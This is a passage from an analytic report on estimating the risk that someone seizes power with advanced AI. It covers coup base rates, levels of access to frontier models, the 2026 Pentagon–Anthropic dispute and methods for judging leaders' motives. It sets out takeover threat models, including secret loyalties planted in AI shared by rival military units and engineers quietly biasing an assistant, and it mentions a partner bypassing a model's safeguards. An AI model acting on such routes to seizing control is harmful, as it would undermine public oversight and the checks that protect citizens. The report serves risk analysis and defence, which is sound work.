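These studies reveal little about the hours after plotters make their move, when most of the army has not been told the plan and has to pick a side. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that a coup is mainly a problem of coordination. Officers want to avoid a civil war inside the army, so each backs the side he expects the others to back. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compares this account with two older ones, which treat a coup either as a battle that the better-armed side should win or as a kind of election that should go to the side more officers prefer.

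Suppose an officer values joining a successful coup at 1, joining a failed one at −4 and staying out at 0. He should join only if he thinks the coup has a better than 80 per cent chance of success. If a broadcast from the captured television station raises his estimate from 70 to 85 per cent, he joins, although nobody's weapons or political opinions have changed. If enough officers reason this way, their expectation that the coup will succeed makes it succeed. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it explains why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations as well as barracks.

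Rank matters because it affects what others believe. A chief of staff can summon the commanders, send orders through the usual channels and say credibly that the army is behind him. A captain who announces that he controls the capital is much harder to believe. Choulis and colleagues note that coups by junior officers tend to be more violent, and that the violence may look like a sign of weakness. On Singh's account, generals should therefore succeed most often and the lowest ranks least often, even if the lower ranks are well armed.

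Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who studied the Middle East and North Africa, add that senior and lower-ranking officers differ in incentives and opportunities as well as capacities. Measures that stop one group may not stop the other, which is another reason to list the two groups as separate candidates.

### Coups by soldiers and self-coups by leaders

Coup attempts have become much rarer. Choulis and colleagues, using Powell and Thyne's dataset, count 123 attempts in the 1960s, 102 in the 1970s, 30 in the 2000s and 22 in the 2010s. Attempts still happen, and Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

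Self-coups seem to be becoming more common, while ordinary coup attempts have become rarer. Glasswings' *What is a self-coup?* (2024), an article by scholars who compile a coup dataset called Colpus, reports the increase in self-coups. In the version that Asia Times published, the scholars count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including South Korea's short-lived martial law of December 2024. Goldsmith's 147 self-coups average two a year, about the same as the rate of ordinary coup attempts in the 2010s, which was down from twelve a year in the 1960s.

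The counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so they can't give an exact ratio for the years since 1990. But they suggest that an analyst should no longer assume the main danger is generals overthrowing presidents. Two self-coups a year among roughly 150 countries is a little over 1 per cent per country per year. That is a reasonable starting estimate for a head of government about whom the analyst knows nothing else, although it is probably too high for a long-established democracy.

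The estimate also depends on what researchers count as a coup attempt. The Colpus scholars include Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and on Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the 2020 election result. The Cline Center codes the events of 6 January 2021 as both an attempted coup by dissidents and an attempted self-coup. An analyst has one recent case in the United States to work from only if they accept at least one of these judgements.

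In 2017, Evo Morales got around Bolivia's presidential term limits with the courts' approval. The Colpus dataset leaves him out because the procedure was constitutional. Its count therefore excludes leaders who concentrate power by legal steps.

### Do armies with more machines attempt more coups?

No army has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines, but many have replaced some with armoured vehicles. Choulis and colleagues asked whether this made coups more likely. It plausibly could, because tanks let a few plotters seize a palace quickly and frighten off resistance, as in Greece in 1967. But new equipment might also keep officers content, and they might not risk starting a fight between two armoured factions because it would be so destructive.

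The researchers counted armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers in each country from 1979 to 2019. Of the 6,153 country-years in their data, 155 had at least one coup attempt. Armies with more vehicles per soldier attempted fewer coups. The yearly chance of an attempt was 3.5 per cent for armies with no armoured vehicles and 1.8 per cent for those at the 75th percentile of mechanisation. Mechanisation had no effect on whether an attempt succeeded, which matches Powell's result.

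The pattern held when the researchers took account of military spending, so generous budgets don't fully explain it. They think the risk of a clash explains it better. In the earlier example, an officer who would lose 4 by joining a failed coup needed to be 80 per cent confident of success. If tanks raise that loss to 9, he needs to be 90 per cent confident, so he no longer joins if his confidence is between 80 and 90 per cent. Tanks are also conspicuous, and their bases are usually outside the capital. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, civilians blocked the gates of some bases and many tanks never got out.

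The evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Mechanisation changes slowly, so the study mostly compares countries with each other, and countries that buy many tanks may be stable for reasons the data don't capture. The researchers also tested whether mechanisation helped to predict coups in data not used to fit the model. They scored each version of the model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen coup year as riskier than a randomly chosen year without one. The average was 82.2 per cent with mechanisation and 81.7 per cent without it, and the version without it did better in three of the ten trials.

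Even a firm result would be hard to extend to AI, because tanks need human crews. More tanks make a failed coup more destructive, but people still decide whether to join, and their uncertainty about one another holds them back. There is no such uncertainty within a robot force that obeys one commander. Small drones could also avoid the blocked gates and slow columns that made tanks poorly suited to surprise. Coups might still be deterred if several independent commanders each had a robot force, since a clash between them could be extremely destructive.

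### What carries over to AI

The distinction between attempting a coup and succeeding at one applies well to AI, because it doesn't depend on any particular weapon. The finding about rival units also applies, provided the units don't share an AI supplier. A presidential guard can stop an army's coup because the plotters don't control the guard. If the guard and the army buy their AI from the same company, a single secret loyalty in that AI could disable both. An analyst judging how well a country's forces check one another should therefore count independent AI suppliers as well as independent commands.

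With AI, too, satisfying a candidate can mean arming him. A large defence contract might persuade the head of an AI company that the existing order suits him, but it would also put his systems inside the armed forces.

The base rates are a poor guide to the places that matter most. According to the LSE students, more than 90 per cent of coups have taken place outside democracies, and rich democracies supply very few cases. Suppose, for illustration, that thirty rich democracies had each gone seventy years without a successful coup. That would be 2,100 country-years with no successes. By the usual statistical rule for events that have never happened, we could then be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was no higher than 3 in 2,100, or one in 700 a year. The same record would also be consistent with a rate of one in a million, and it would be an even weaker guide to the future if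 AI changed how coups work.

Powell and Thyne count only plotters from inside the state, so there is no base rate for the leaders of AI companies. About half of past attempts succeeded, but those odds don't apply to company leaders, because most of the plotters already commanded soldiers.

The biggest difficulty is that the best theory of why coups succeed is about human cooperation. In Singh's account, officers hesitate because they can't be sure of one another, and nearly everything rulers do to prevent coups is meant to increase that uncertainty. Fully automating an army would remove the hesitation. Partial automation could matter sooner, because a plotter who showed that he controlled even some of an army's AI weapons might convince the remaining human soldiers that he had already won. They would then support him for the reason Singh gives.

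An analyst can use historical coup rates for generals and heads of government as long as their plans would still need thousands of people to cooperate, and widen the range around those rates as armies automate. For a company leader, the starting figure has to come from judgement about means, motive and opportunity, and the analyst should label it as a judgement, not a base rate.

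## Judging means: access to frontier AI and the other assets control requires

Means are the best of the three factors to judge first, because contracts, data centres and chains of command leave more evidence than intentions do. The analyst needs to know how much control a candidate has over AI and what else they would need in order to govern.

### Four levels of access to AI

Separating four levels of access is more useful than writing "has access to AI" beside a name, because nearly every candidate can use AI in some form.

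*Public access* means using a model that anyone can buy. The developer can log the candidate's requests, refuse some of them and close the account. The candidate's opponents can also use the same model.

*Privileged access* means using a model that the public can't, because the developer either hasn't released it or has removed restrictions that apply to ordinary customers. A general with privileged access might get help that ordinary customers can't. He still depends on the people who run the model, since they can cut him off.

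*Control of computing power* means deciding what the chips do. It matters because a developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies at once, and customers use 95 per cent of that capacity. An executive who can redirect the other 5 per cent has 50,000 AI workers, while an official with 200 accounts on the same model has 200.

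*Control of training* means deciding what the next model learns, what it refuses and whom it obeys. Someone with this control can change the model's rules for every later user, including an army, while anyone without it has to work within the existing rules.

A candidate may have one level of access without the others. A cloud company may own the chips another company uses to train its models but have no say in the training. A researcher who writes the training instructions may need a manager's approval to start a large job. The analyst should therefore record each level separately rather than give a candidate one overall score for AI.

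### Where the candidates stand in 2026

Leaders of frontier AI companies are the only candidates who routinely have all four levels, subject to whatever checks their boards impose. The US government funded much of the research behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, but private companies now pay for most AI development. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. Even so, a company may depend on someone else's chips. Anthropic, for example, gets some of its computing power from Amazon, which is also one of its major investors.

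National executives mostly have the same access to frontier AI as the public, plus whatever privileged access companies grant them. The US president gained more in 2026. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Conner for the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, the administration now decides what standards new frontier models must meet, who can use them early and when companies may release them. Officials reportedly finalised the rules in early August but didn't publish them. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the rules covered.

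The president doesn't decide how the companies use their chips or write their training instructions. But the Center for American Progress article warns that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. Such demands would give the administration a limited form of control over training.

A head of government elsewhere usually has much less. Segal says the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are trying to build up their own chips, data centres or energy supply to depend less on Washington and Beijing. He doubts that many will succeed if frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of money and electricity.

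Militaries get privileged access through contracts. OpenAI has agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, and Segal reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran. An officer with this kind of access can use a powerful model for military work but can't retrain it.

The Chinese Communist Party can influence AI companies without owning them, because it sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards the government's goals. Its leaders could probably direct a Chinese company's chips and training if they insisted, but they would have fewer chips to direct. As of May 2025, China had about 15 per cent of the world's performance from GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work together, and the United States had about 75 per cent. A party leader may therefore have more control over AI companies than a US president does, but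 over companies with weaker systems.

A small coalition has the combined means of its members. For example, a defence minister with privileged access to frontier AI could use it for military purposes on a large scale if a company's head of infrastructure provided the chips.

### Why inventors often lose the gains

Economists have studied a similar problem in business, where the inventor of a valuable product often fails to profit from it. Teece's *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) argues that when others can easily copy an invention, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things a company needs to make and sell it. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* restates the argument and adds that followers, customers and suppliers are often the main winners, and that innovators often lose because they can't manufacture competitively.

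Suppose a small laboratory invents a better car battery but has no factory or dealers. If three other laboratories can make a similar battery within a year, a carmaker can make the laboratories compete for its business and keep most of the profit. If nobody else can make one, the carmaker and the laboratory need each other equally.

Complementary assets are what a candidate needs besides AI to gain control. Whoever is hardest to replace has the most leverage. Suppose a general's plan has a 60 per cent chance of success with the leading company's AI and a 55 per cent chance with the runner-up's. The leading company adds only five percentage points, so its chief executive can't demand much in return. If the plan had only a 10 per cent chance with the runner-up's AI, the leading company would add 50 points, and its chief executive might end up as the senior partner.

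So an analyst needs to know how far ahead a company is, as well as how good its model is. A large lead, secret methods and scarce chips make a company harder to replace.

Unlike a laboratory and a carmaker that divide their profits under a contract, usurpers have no court to enforce their bargain. Once they have won, the general could have the chief executive arrested, or the chief executive could turn out to have planted a secret loyalty in the general's weapons.

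### What political control requires

A candidate who wants to control a country needs at least six things besides AI. Legitimacy is people's belief that they ought to obey, so a ruler who has it doesn't have to force them. Armed force deters or defeats those who resist. An administration carries out decisions, such as collecting taxes and paying salaries. Factories and energy supply weapons, food, chips and electricity. Money pays people to keep working until the taxes come in. Communication channels carry orders and let a usurper convince people that everyone else is already obeying, which was very important in past coups.

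The table gives a rough judgement of who holds what. It leaves out small coalitions, which combine the entries of their members.

| Asset | AI company leaders | National executives | Militaries | Ruling parties in autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | All four levels | Public and some privileged access; in the US, a say over releases | Privileged access by contract | Strong influence over domestic companies; weaker models in China's case |
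| Legitimacy | Little outside the company | Strong while they keep to the law | Public respect, but no accepted right to rule | Claimed without free elections, so hard to measure |
| Armed force | None | Legal command | Direct control | Command through party and state |
| Administration | Company staff and AI agents | Civil service | Military staff and logistics | Civil service and party organisation |
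| Factories and energy | Data centres, many of them rented | Regulation, purchasing and emergency powers | Bases and stockpiles; most weapons come from contractors | State companies and pressure on private ones |
| Money | Very large, but investors expect returns | Taxes, usually with a legislature's approval | A budget that others set | Taxes and state banks |
| Communication channels | AI assistants that many people consult | Press attention and official broadcasts | Secure military networks | State media and censorship |

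These entries describe what each candidate can use lawfully in ordinary times, but much less may be available for a seizure of power. A president has legal command of the army, but soldiers might refuse to close the legislature. For each asset, the analyst should estimate how many people would have to help misuse it and how many of them would realise what they were doing. A president might need several hundred soldiers, all of whom could see that they were closing the legislature. A chief executive who wanted an AI assistant to favour one side in a political crisis might need five engineers, some of whom might think they were fixing a bug.

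The table also helps identify dangerous coalitions. If a company leader allied with a national executive, the leader would gain armed force, public legitimacy and a civil service, and the executive would gain control of computing power and training. An alliance between two company leaders would add less because their assets are mostly the same, although it would deprive everyone else of an alternative supplier.

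### Which assets AI could replace

A company leader wouldn't need a partner if AI could supply the missing assets, and Forethought argues that it could eventually supply many of them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run between one and ten billion copies of an AI, assuming the AI surpasses top human experts and needs no more computation than a human brain. Each copy would work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

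That would be far more labour than the whole world now puts into weapons research, hacking and strategic planning. Some copies could design weapons. Others could plan a political campaign, write its propaganda or search a constitution for loopholes, and others could do the work of a government's staff. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, 5 million expert workers would outnumber most countries' civil services.

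Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and making drones. He thinks a country whose AI was three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

But the marines had rifles that someone had to make. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once manufacturers scale up production. Manufacturers would have to build the factories before robot workers and soldiers could become that cheap. Forethought also concedes that robotics needs significant technical progress before robots can match people at every task.

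Production matters because faster design alone can only shorten part of the time it takes to field a new weapon. Suppose a weapon takes four years to design and six years to test and mass-produce. If AI makes the design work a hundred times faster, the total falls from ten years to just over six. Making design a hundred times faster again saves only about two more weeks. To get well below six years, AI would have to speed up testing and production too. A candidate who planned to take over weapons an army already has could skip most of this delay, so the number of automated weapons in service matters more in the short run than the number AI could design.

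Medicine is a real example of the same problem. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to win American or European approval, and he expects a flood of AI-designed drugs to overload regulators unless they reform. A usurper could ignore regulators but would still have to wait for physical tests whose results AI couldn't predict.

Public consent is even harder to create. AI might help persuade people that a new ruler deserves their obedience, but people who know that the ruler controls the AI have a reason to distrust it. Consent would matter less if robots replaced the soldiers and workers who might refuse to obey, but the robots and the factories needed are slow to build.

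The order is therefore easier to predict than the dates. Planning, staff work and hacking likely come first. According to Amodei, AI models already write most of the code at the major AI companies, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real dangers to cybersecurity. Where routine administration falls depends on how quickly governments adopt AI, and armed force, factories and energy probably come last.

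Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. In June 2026, Amodei expected his "country of geniuses" to arrive if current trends continued for another year or two. Segal warns that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. For now, an analyst can reasonably assume that a company leader has a very large and capable staff, but not an army.

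### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Two conflicts in 2026 tested who can take AI away from whom, and showed how much control each side had. Neither is evidence that anyone involved was trying to seize power.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology, drawing on a later court opinion.

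Hegseth wanted privileged access to Claude without a veto by Anthropic. The company said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The government argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses its tools. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026).

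The government then used its position as a customer. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), an update from a law firm, notes that no American company had received this designation before. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result.

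Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she pointed out that the Pentagon kept seeking to work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

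On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. The majority also held that a company could be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent.

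Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, raises the same concern. If the ruling stands, contract terms will be a weaker check on how a government uses AI, because a company that enforces them could lose its government business. The ruling may not stand, since Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court probably would.

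The dispute is a good test of Teece's argument. The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic supply an unrestricted Claude and gained no say over how the company trained it. But it didn't need to, because OpenAI, another frontier company, signed a contract for classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal therefore hurt Anthropic much more than it hurt the Pentagon.

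Replacing a supplier still takes time, as the 180-day deadline suggests. The Pentagon was still using Claude for the Iran operations when it designated Anthropic a risk. A supplier in Anthropic's position might therefore have much more leverage in a week-long crisis than Anthropic had in a dispute that lasted months.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

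*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the different reasons the two sides gave for the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Anthropic replied that the partner had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

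The Commerce Department probably relied on export-control rules, which allow it to require a licence by sending a company a letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to foreign remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing law didn't cover it.

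No court settled the question before the dispute ended. About two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that the company restored access the next day.

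The government had removed public access worldwide in a single evening. Anthropic kept its chips and its control of training, and the order didn't apply to its American employees. A longer ban might have weakened that control too, because it would have kept foreign researchers away from the models. Rozenshtein notes that some of those researchers might have been needed to fix the problem.

A president who can only switch a model off can stop rivals from using it, but can't use it to write a battle plan. The list of trusted partners gave the government the more valuable power to choose who could use a model that the public couldn't. On 26 June OpenAI also agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. A government that can delay a public release and influence who gets early access could make access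 exclusive without training its own model.

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. The effect would depend on the length of the delay and how much better the new model is. The government approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 by 8 July, and a twelve-day head start with a somewhat better model would probably not decide an election, though a year with a far better one might.

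A government veto can also protect the public. In his June essay, Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to block models that outside testing found too dangerous. He wanted to limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. An analyst should count the power to block a model among a national executive's means even if officials have used it responsibly so far, because the next president will inherit it.

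### What an analyst should record

The two conflicts suggest what to look for. For each candidate, the analyst should write down the answers to these questions, with the date and the source:

- Which unreleased or unrestricted models can the candidate use, and does anyone independent review the logs?
- Can the candidate reassign a large block of chips without a second person's approval? If the chips are rented, who could cut them off?
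- Who approves the rules that the developer trains its models to follow?
- What uses do the candidate's AI contracts forbid, how many other suppliers could step in, and how many months would the switch take?
- Who gets new models early, who chooses them, and is the list public?
- How many weapons and government services already run on AI, and whose orders do those systems accept?
- How many drones or robots did the country's factories actually deliver last year? Planned production belongs in a separate column.

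Many of the answers will be secret, and the analyst should mark those as unknown instead of scoring them low.

Past actions are better evidence of someone's means than documents describing their powers. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order stating that its provisions on frontier models did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to force two models off the market. Anyone who had judged the president's means from the order alone would have badly underestimated them.

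The most common error in judging means is to treat a strong model as power in itself. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had two of the most capable models in the world, and it took them offline because of a letter from a government department. The error is easy to make because companies publish test scores for their models, but there is no published measure of how many soldiers would obey a chief executive. One way to avoid it is to write down who would carry out a candidate's first illegal order, and why.

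## Judging motive: what words and conduct reveal about ambition

An analyst can count a candidate's chips and soldiers, but has to infer what the candidate wants from words and behaviour. Both can mislead, because ambitious people have good reasons to sound modest and many people who sound grandiose would never break a law.

### Office, control of a project and unchecked rule

People use "ambition" for at least three different desires. Some leaders want to be president or chief executive, but they accept the limits of the job and leave when they lose it. Others want to keep control of a project, usually one they started. A founder may fight investors for years over voting shares without caring who governs the country. A few want to rule without checks, so they object to anyone having the power to overrule or remove them.

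Only the wish for unchecked rule is a direct motive for concentrating power, but other wishes can turn into it. A president who only wanted office may attack the courts when he is about to lose it, and some people start to want unchecked rule only when they get an opportunity. The analyst should therefore record which wish each piece of evidence supports. Running for president three times is good evidence that someone wants office, but little evidence of how they would treat a judge who ruled against them.

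### How far a statement should move an estimate

Suppose 5 per cent of the leaders in some group want to rule without checks, and that 60 per cent of them, but only 20 per cent of the rest, would say in an interview something like "the country needs a strong hand". Among 1,000 leaders, 30 of the 50 who want unchecked rule would make the statement, along with 190 of the other 950. The chance that a leader who made it wants unchecked rule is therefore 30 in 220, or 13.6 per cent.

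The estimate has nearly tripled, but the odds are still more than six to one against. Similar statements in later interviews are rarely independent evidence, because a politician who finds a line that audiences like will repeat it. An analyst who treated the first statement and two later ones as independent would reach 59 per cent.

Private words usually deserve more weight than public ones, because the speaker has less reason to perform. This is partly why the emails between OpenAI's founders, which came out in litigation, are interesting.

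### Conduct that costs something

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, sets out the standard theory of why conduct is better evidence of motive than words. In this theory, an action is costly if it uses up significant resources that the actor can't recover, or severely limits what they can do later. An action that does neither is equally easy for people with good and bad intentions, so observers should learn nothing from it.

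An act of restraint helps us judge motive only if it is a greater sacrifice for someone who wants unchecked rule than for someone who doesn't. A large gift to charity is expensive, but a would-be autocrat can afford it as easily as anyone else. If you give an independent board the power to dismiss you, you give up little if you never mean to defy it, but a great deal if you do. The table ranks some common evidence of restraint by how much it requires someone to give up, from least to most.

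| Evidence | Cost to someone who wants unchecked rule | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and interviews | Almost none | Speakers choose words to suit the audience |
| A published policy that the leader can change alone | Some embarrassment on breaking it | The leader can drop it once it starts to bind |
| An outside audit | Loss of secrecy | The leader may pick the auditor or limit what the auditor sees |
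| Giving up control rights, such as a majority of votes | Loss of the power to overrule others | Allies may hold the rights on the leader's behalf |
| Leaving office on time | Loss of the office | A loyal successor may leave the old leader in charge |

Suppose the leader who praised a strong hand then accepts an audit by people she can't dismiss. If 10 per cent of leaders who want unchecked rule would accept such an audit, and 50 per cent of other leaders would, then 3 of the 30 who want unchecked rule and 95 of the 190 who don't remain. The estimated chance that she wants unchecked rule falls from 13.6 per cent to about 3 per cent, lower than before she gave the interview.

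Suppose instead that she dismisses the auditors even though half her cabinet resigns over it. If 40 per cent of those who want unchecked rule would do this, and only 2 per cent of the others, that leaves 12 of the 30 and about 4 of the 190. The estimate rises to 76 per cent. All these percentages are invented, and an analyst will have to guess the real ones. But conduct that is very rare in one kind of leader and much more common in the other will always change the estimate a lot.

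### How officials have read foreign leaders

Governments have long had to guess at foreign leaders' intentions, and they often haven't followed the theory. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term.

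Officials disagreed about which actions were informative. Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office, who distrusted Germany from the start, read many of its actions from 1934 onwards as hostile. Nevile Henderson, who took a much milder view of Germany, discounted many of the same actions. In the United States, Caspar Weinberger never revised his belief that the Soviet Union was expansionist, even after Mikhail Gorbachev made costly concessions. Cyrus Vance still thought the Soviets were mere opportunists even after they invaded Afghanistan.

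Leaders also put great trust in the impressions they form by meeting people. Neville Chamberlain relied on Hitler's private assurances, and talks with Gorbachev did a lot to change Reagan's mind about Soviet intentions. Yarhi-Milo did not test who judged correctly, but in hindsight Chamberlain's impression was disastrously wrong and Reagan's held up much better. Both men presumably felt they had seen something real, though Reagan also had Gorbachev's concessions to go on.

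The intelligence agencies made a different mistake by inferring intentions largely from counts of weapons. Some American estimates were also circular, because analysts had assumed certain Soviet intentions when they estimated Soviet capabilities. Someone ranking AI companies could easily make the same mistake of inferring motive from means. A chief executive might build an enormous data centre to dominate the country, or only to beat a competitor. The data centre belongs under means, and counting it again under motive would inflate the score.

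### Scoring leaders by their choice of words

Psychologists have tried to judge motive from words more systematically. Margaret Hermann developed leadership trait analysis to assess politicians who would not take a personality test. A coder, now usually a computer program, scores a leader's interview answers for seven traits, including need for power, distrust of others and belief in one's own ability to control events. The score for need for power depends on how often the leader's verbs express an attempt to gain, keep or restore influence over other people, for example by threatening them or giving unsolicited advice. Hermann prefers unscripted answers, because speechwriters write speeches, and recommends using at least fifty answers of a hundred words or more.

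She compared her profiles of 21 leaders with ratings by journalists and former officials who had observed them, and reported an average correlation of 0.84. That is high, though the journalists had seen many of the same public performances as the coders. The bigger limitation is that a high score for need for power doesn't show that a leader wants to rule without checks. Stephen Dyson applied the method to Tony Blair's answers in the House of Commons and found a high need for power and a strong belief in his ability to control events. These traits may help explain why Blair took Britain into the Iraq war against so much opposition. But he also gave up office in 2007 under pressure from his own party, which someone who wanted to rule without checks would have resisted much harder.

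Operational-code analysis looks at a leader's beliefs about politics. Nathan Leites began it with a study of the Soviet Politburo, and Alexander George turned it into ten questions, such as whether political life is mostly conflict or harmony and how far anyone can control events. Later researchers, led by Stephen Walker, answer these questions by scoring verbs. One index takes the verbs a leader uses about his own side and subtracts the hostile share from the cooperative share. With 150 cooperative verbs and 50 hostile ones, the score is 0.75 − 0.25, or +0.5. If the counts a year later are 90 and 110, the score falls to −0.1.

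A fall like that is worth investigating, but it could come from a war or a new speechwriter as well as a new ambition. Jonathan Renshon compared John F. Kennedy's public statements with his private ones and found that they reflected broadly similar beliefs. But a leader who was planning a self-coup would have far more reason to hide his or her private beliefs in public. Researchers have mostly used both methods to explain foreign policy after the event, so neither has a real record of forecasting who will seize power.

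### Dark traits

Other researchers look for dangerous personalities. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), focus on four traits: Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating people), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had strongly malevolent personalities, and that similar people could do even greater harm with advanced AI. They think people with such traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

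The studies behind that last claim are small or indirect. Paul Babiak and colleagues (2010) assessed 203 managers whose companies had picked them for development programmes. About 4 per cent, or about eight people, reached a common research threshold for psychopathy, a higher share than in the general population. The 203 weren't a random sample of managers, let alone of chief executives.

Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) asked historians and biographers to rate the personalities of 42 American presidents. Bolder presidents tended to get better ratings for leadership and crisis management. Some psychologists count boldness as part of psychopathy, so a supposedly dark trait can be useful in a president who obeys the law. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) found that experts give darker ratings to politicians with autocratic tendencies than to other politicians. As Althaus and Baumann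 acknowledge, those experts may be biased. If an expert already regards someone as an autocrat, the personality rating isn't independent evidence.

People can also hide dangerous traits. Many studies of psychopathy use prisoners, who are often impulsive, but the most dangerous people probably have enough self-control to stay out of prison and enough charm to seem selfless. They can lie on a questionnaire and may have fooled the colleagues an investigator would interview. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that people can't manipulate, perhaps using brain scans, but that would require a lot of scientific progress. For now, a personality rating made from a distance should change an estimate only slightly.

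### Fanatical ideology

Someone can do terrible things in power without being a psychopath. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), Althaus and his co-authors define fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. By their count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though they admit that the list depends on debatable choices, such as splitting the Second World War into several entries.

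This definition helps an analyst avoid treating every strong conviction as a warning sign. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he remained open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. A leader would be more worrying if he could name no evidence that would change his mind and no method he would refuse to use.

A doctoral student in sociology, commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, objected that danger also comes from worldviews that seem rational and benevolent to the people who hold them. The student cited the massacre of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged in the name of freedom. One of the essay's authors replied that fanatical anti-communism drove American support for the killings, and that liberal principles condemn them. Even if that reply is right,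 the officials involved would have described themselves as defenders of liberal democracy, so a leader's stated ideology is a poor substitute for checking which methods that leader has already excused.

### Who reaches the top and how office changes them

The starting figure, 5 per cent in the earlier example, should reflect how common the desire to rule without checks is among people in top jobs, not in the general population. Suppose 1 per cent of people have this desire, and they are five times as likely as others to reach a top job because they try harder and have fewer scruples. They would then hold about 5 per cent of top jobs. If they had the same advantage at two successive stages, such as entering politics and winning the leadership, their share would be about 20 per cent. Nobody knows the real advantage, and ruthlessness may be a handicap in some careers, so an analyst should try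 several starting figures.

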